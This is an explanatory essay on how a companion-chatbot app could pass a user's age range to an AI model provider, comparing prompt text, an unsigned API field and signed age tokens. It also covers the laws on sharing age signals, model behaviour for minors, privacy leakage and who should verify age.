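### Three ways to send an age

The sample requests below are simplified, and their age fields are invented. An app can already state a user's age in the system prompt. The unsigned field and the signed token are hypothetical, and no model provider is known to accept either.

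**Age in the system prompt.** Harbor adds a sentence to the instructions that describe Theo:

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "instructions": "You are Theo, a musician. The user is 13 to 15. No romance.",
  "input": "can't sleep, chem test first period",
  "safety_identifier": "u_8f31"
}
```

This works with any provider, and Harbor doesn't need anyone's permission to build it. The provider has to trust Harbor about the age, and Harbor has to trust Ines's phone. But the model receives the age as ordinary text, so if Ines insists that she is really 20, it might treat her as 20. The sentence stating her age might lose influence over a long conversation, as apparently happened with the toys that PIRG tested. If Theo's instructions also introduce the user as his 21-year-old girlfriend, the model has to resolve two conflicting ages.

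**An unsigned field.** Harbor puts the age in a labelled slot outside the instructions:

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "instructions": "You are Theo, a musician.",
  "input": "can't sleep, chem test first period",
  "safety_identifier": "u_8f31",
  "user_age": { "range": "13-15", "source": "parent_declared" }
}
```

Payment companies already do something similar. PayPal's *AgeVerificationValue* describes a field that records whether someone confirmed a customer's age, with an optional entry for the method: self-declaration, an ID check or a third party. It would be better for a model provider to require the method, because an "18+" based on a passport should be treated differently from one based on a date the user typed.

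The provider still has to take Harbor's word for a user's age, but its software could use the signal to switch on protections for minors that neither Theo's instructions nor Ines's arguments can switch off. The provider could also compare the ages an app reports across its users. If an app marks all 100,000 of them as verified adults, either its age checks are very strict or some entries are false, and the provider would know which customer to investigate. A false entry would also be a false statement about a particular user, which is easier to act on than a broken promise to follow the rules. A routing service that rewrites requests for several providers would have to copy the age field into each new request, or the provider wouldn't receive it.

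**A signed token.** Here the age checker, not Harbor, writes the statement. The 34-year-old who plays a pupil at a school for wizards has shown his passport to a vendor, which has issued this token:

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "instructions": "You are Theo, a musician.",
  "input": "the headmaster has written to my parents",
  "safety_identifier": "u_52c7",
  "session": "s_204",
  "age_token": {
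    "issuer": "agecheck.example",
    "audience": "model-provider.example",
    "operator": "harbor",
    "user": "u_52c7",
    "session": "s_204",
    "range": "18+",
    "method": "id_document",
    "expires": "2026-12-05T23:00:00Z",
    "signature": "MEUCIQ..."
  }
}
```

The vendor computes the signature from the rest of the token, using a key that only the vendor holds. The provider uses the matching public key to confirm that the vendor issued exactly this token. If Harbor changed "13-15" to "18+" in a user's token, the signature would no longer match.

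A valid signature shows only that the vendor once confirmed that someone was an adult. Without the "user" entry, Harbor could copy this man's token onto every other user's requests, including Ines's, and the signature would still be valid. The entry lets the provider see that the token belongs to u_52c7 while Ines's request comes from u_8f31, and reject the token. The session and expiry time prevent an old token from being used as proof of age for whoever uses the account months later.

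These entries make cheating harder but don't prevent it, because Harbor assigns the user IDs and could send Ines's messages under the man's ID. If it put thousands of users under one ID, the provider would see hundreds of simultaneous conversations at all hours, but it might not notice two users sharing an ID. A stronger version would keep a secret key on the man's phone and have the phone answer a fresh challenge from the provider in each session. Harbor then couldn't reuse his token while his phone was switched off, though he could still hand the phone to his daughter.

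The provider must also decide which age checkers to accept, since a careless or dishonest one can sign a false result. Apple's and Google's signals can't simply replace the token, because neither company's documentation describes a signature that Harbor could pass on. The AVPA similarly argues that device settings don't give websites an authenticated signal, a record of how the check was done or a contractual guarantee of accuracy. Its members sell checks that could supply all three, so they would benefit if these were required, but a provider would need them too.

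| Design | Status | Whom the provider must trust | What the provider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in the system prompt | Possible today | Harbor, and Harbor's source for the age | That the sentence is in the request |
| Unsigned field | Hypothetical for model APIs | Harbor, and Harbor's source for the age | Patterns across Harbor's users |
| Signed token | Hypothetical for model APIs; age checkers already issue reusable proofs to websites | The age checker about the age; Harbor about who is using the session | Who issued the token, for which user and session, and that nobody altered it |

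The unsigned field seems the best next step. It would be easy to add and would work with the age ranges that Apple and Google already supply. A provider could later require a signed token only for features that minors must not have, such as sexual role-play, so most users would never need one.

### Whether Harbor may pass the signal on

The laws that give Harbor an age range also restrict how Harbor can use it. California forbids sharing the signal with a third party "for a purpose not required by this title". The same law requires Harbor to use the signal to comply with other laws, so Harbor could argue that it has to send Ines's age range to the model, since the model writes the replies. That argument is reasonable, but the law's text doesn't settle it. It would be weaker if the provider also kept the ages for its own statistics.

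Utah's amended law prohibits sharing age data from an app store with any third party (Folks, 2026, *Utah First State To Amend Its App Store Accountability Act*). Google's terms, as last modified in October 2025, allow only the requesting app to use the age information, and only to provide age-appropriate experiences in compliance with the law (Google's *Play Age Signals overview*). Even so, k-ID, an age-check company that works with games, already accepts Apple's and Google's signals from its customers' apps. Sharing the signals with a vendor hired to handle ages is easier to defend than sharing them with a company hired to generate Theo's replies.

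The provider can't get around this by requesting an age signal directly from the phone. California bars anyone from requesting a signal unless a law requires them to, and its definition of an application excludes software components that consumers can't get as stand-alone apps.

Harbor could avoid much of the problem by sending an instruction instead of an age. If it sends "no romance" for minors, for adults who haven't proved their age and for adults who just want a friend, the instruction doesn't identify Ines as a child. The provider can still enforce the instruction, but it can't tell how many minors use Harbor, and it can't apply protections that Harbor hasn't asked for.

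### What the model should change

Once the model learns that Ines is under 16, it should stop playing her boyfriend, regardless of Theo's instructions. It should refuse sexual role-play, follow the stricter rules on self-harm and dangerous activities, and be clear that it is an AI. In New York, it would also have to stop claiming to have feelings and stop flattering her. It could still help her revise for the chemistry test. Harbor itself would have to change Theo's memories, the notifications and the rest of the app.

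ChatGPT for Teens is one way to apply such a rule. Users placed in it can't switch off its protections, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. The API equivalent would be a signal that can make the model stricter than the operator's instructions but never looser. If the signal is missing, the user's age should count as unknown, and romance should stay off until Harbor supplies better evidence. That default would annoy many adults at first, but without it an operator could avoid every restriction by leaving the field blank.

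The signal will sometimes conflict with the conversation. If the field lists Ines as an adult and she writes, outside any story, that she is 15, the model should act on what she wrote and the provider should tell Harbor. An abrupt change could hurt a lonely teenager who has talked to Theo for months, so the model should stay available for ordinary conversation and explain that it can't continue the romance.

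Some providers' terms give operators a reason not to send an honest age signal. Every Gemini request marked "13-15" would be evidence that Harbor had broken Google's rule on minors. A request marked "under 13" could show OpenAI that Harbor was sending data OpenAI's business terms forbid. A provider that wants accurate ages would have to promise not to punish operators for reporting a minor, so long as they protect that user. Providers may also hesitate to accept the signal, since they would then know about minors they might otherwise have overlooked.

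### What an age range gives away

An age range reveals less than a birth date, but it can eventually reveal the birth date too. If Harbor sends Ines's range with every message, the provider will see it change from "13-15" to "16-17" on the day she turns 16. Winecoff and Cooper list this among the risks of age ranges, and add that the ranges can help companies recognise a device from its combined characteristics. Harbor could reduce the risk by sending only "minor" or "not known to be an adult" and updating the signal on a fixed date each month.

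Google lets an app choose its own age cutoffs, but no more than three, at least two years apart, and the app can change them only once a year. Without these restrictions, a developer could narrow down a user's age by asking whether they were over 14, then over 15, then over 16.

An age range stored beside intimate chats is as risky as a stored age flag, so the provider should delete the range after generating the reply. If the age checker had to issue a new signed token for each session, it would also learn when Ines or anyone else opened Harbor. A wallet app that creates each proof on the phone would avoid this.

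Winecoff and Cooper would have operating systems send age signals only to apps that the law requires to act on them. California instead requires app developers in general to request a signal, so a recipe app will learn that Ines is under 16 even if it doesn't need to change anything for her.

### Who should assess age?

Large technology companies tend to prefer that someone else verify users' ages. In February 2025, Meta, X and Snap wrote to South Dakota legislators to praise a bill that would make app stores do it, according to New America's *App Stores vs. Platforms* (2025). Apple argued that year that a mall doesn't check everyone's birth date at the entrance just because one shop inside sells alcohol (Biometric Update's *Apple volleys age verification question back to sites and apps*). Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and media at the London School of Economics, called the pattern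 "passing of the buck" and attributed it to fear of liability and a wish to keep sign-up easy, in an interview for *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The case for getting a user's age from the phone or app store is mainly practical. A parent can enter a child's age once, and the child doesn't have to give a selfie or passport to dozens of apps, some of them run by companies as small as Nomi. This would have worked for Ines, whose phone already had the correct birth date.

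The case against relying on it is that Apple and Google know very little about what happens inside an app. A store can block Harbor or allow it, but it can't turn off Theo's flirting while leaving the chemistry help on. App reviews don't solve this. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, told Stokel-Walker that Apple's reviewers have about 13 minutes per app. New America prefers checks by the service itself, partly because they also cover the web and apply only where someone wants restricted material.

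Age checks can become more common when a regulator enforces them. The AVPA cites figures from the British regulator Ofcom, which found age assurance on 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services in June 2026, up from 41 in August 2025. These figures don't measure how many teenagers get past the checks.

Winecoff and Cooper divide the work in a way that suits companion apps, with the operating system supplying an age range and the app developer responsible for deciding whether it is good enough. Harbor could accept the phone's range when it shows a minor, and ask for a selfie or document before giving anyone else the romantic version of Theo. The AVPA also wants a further check close to the risky feature. Its members would earn money from that check, but without it one wrong birth date on a phone would give a 15-year-old the adult version.
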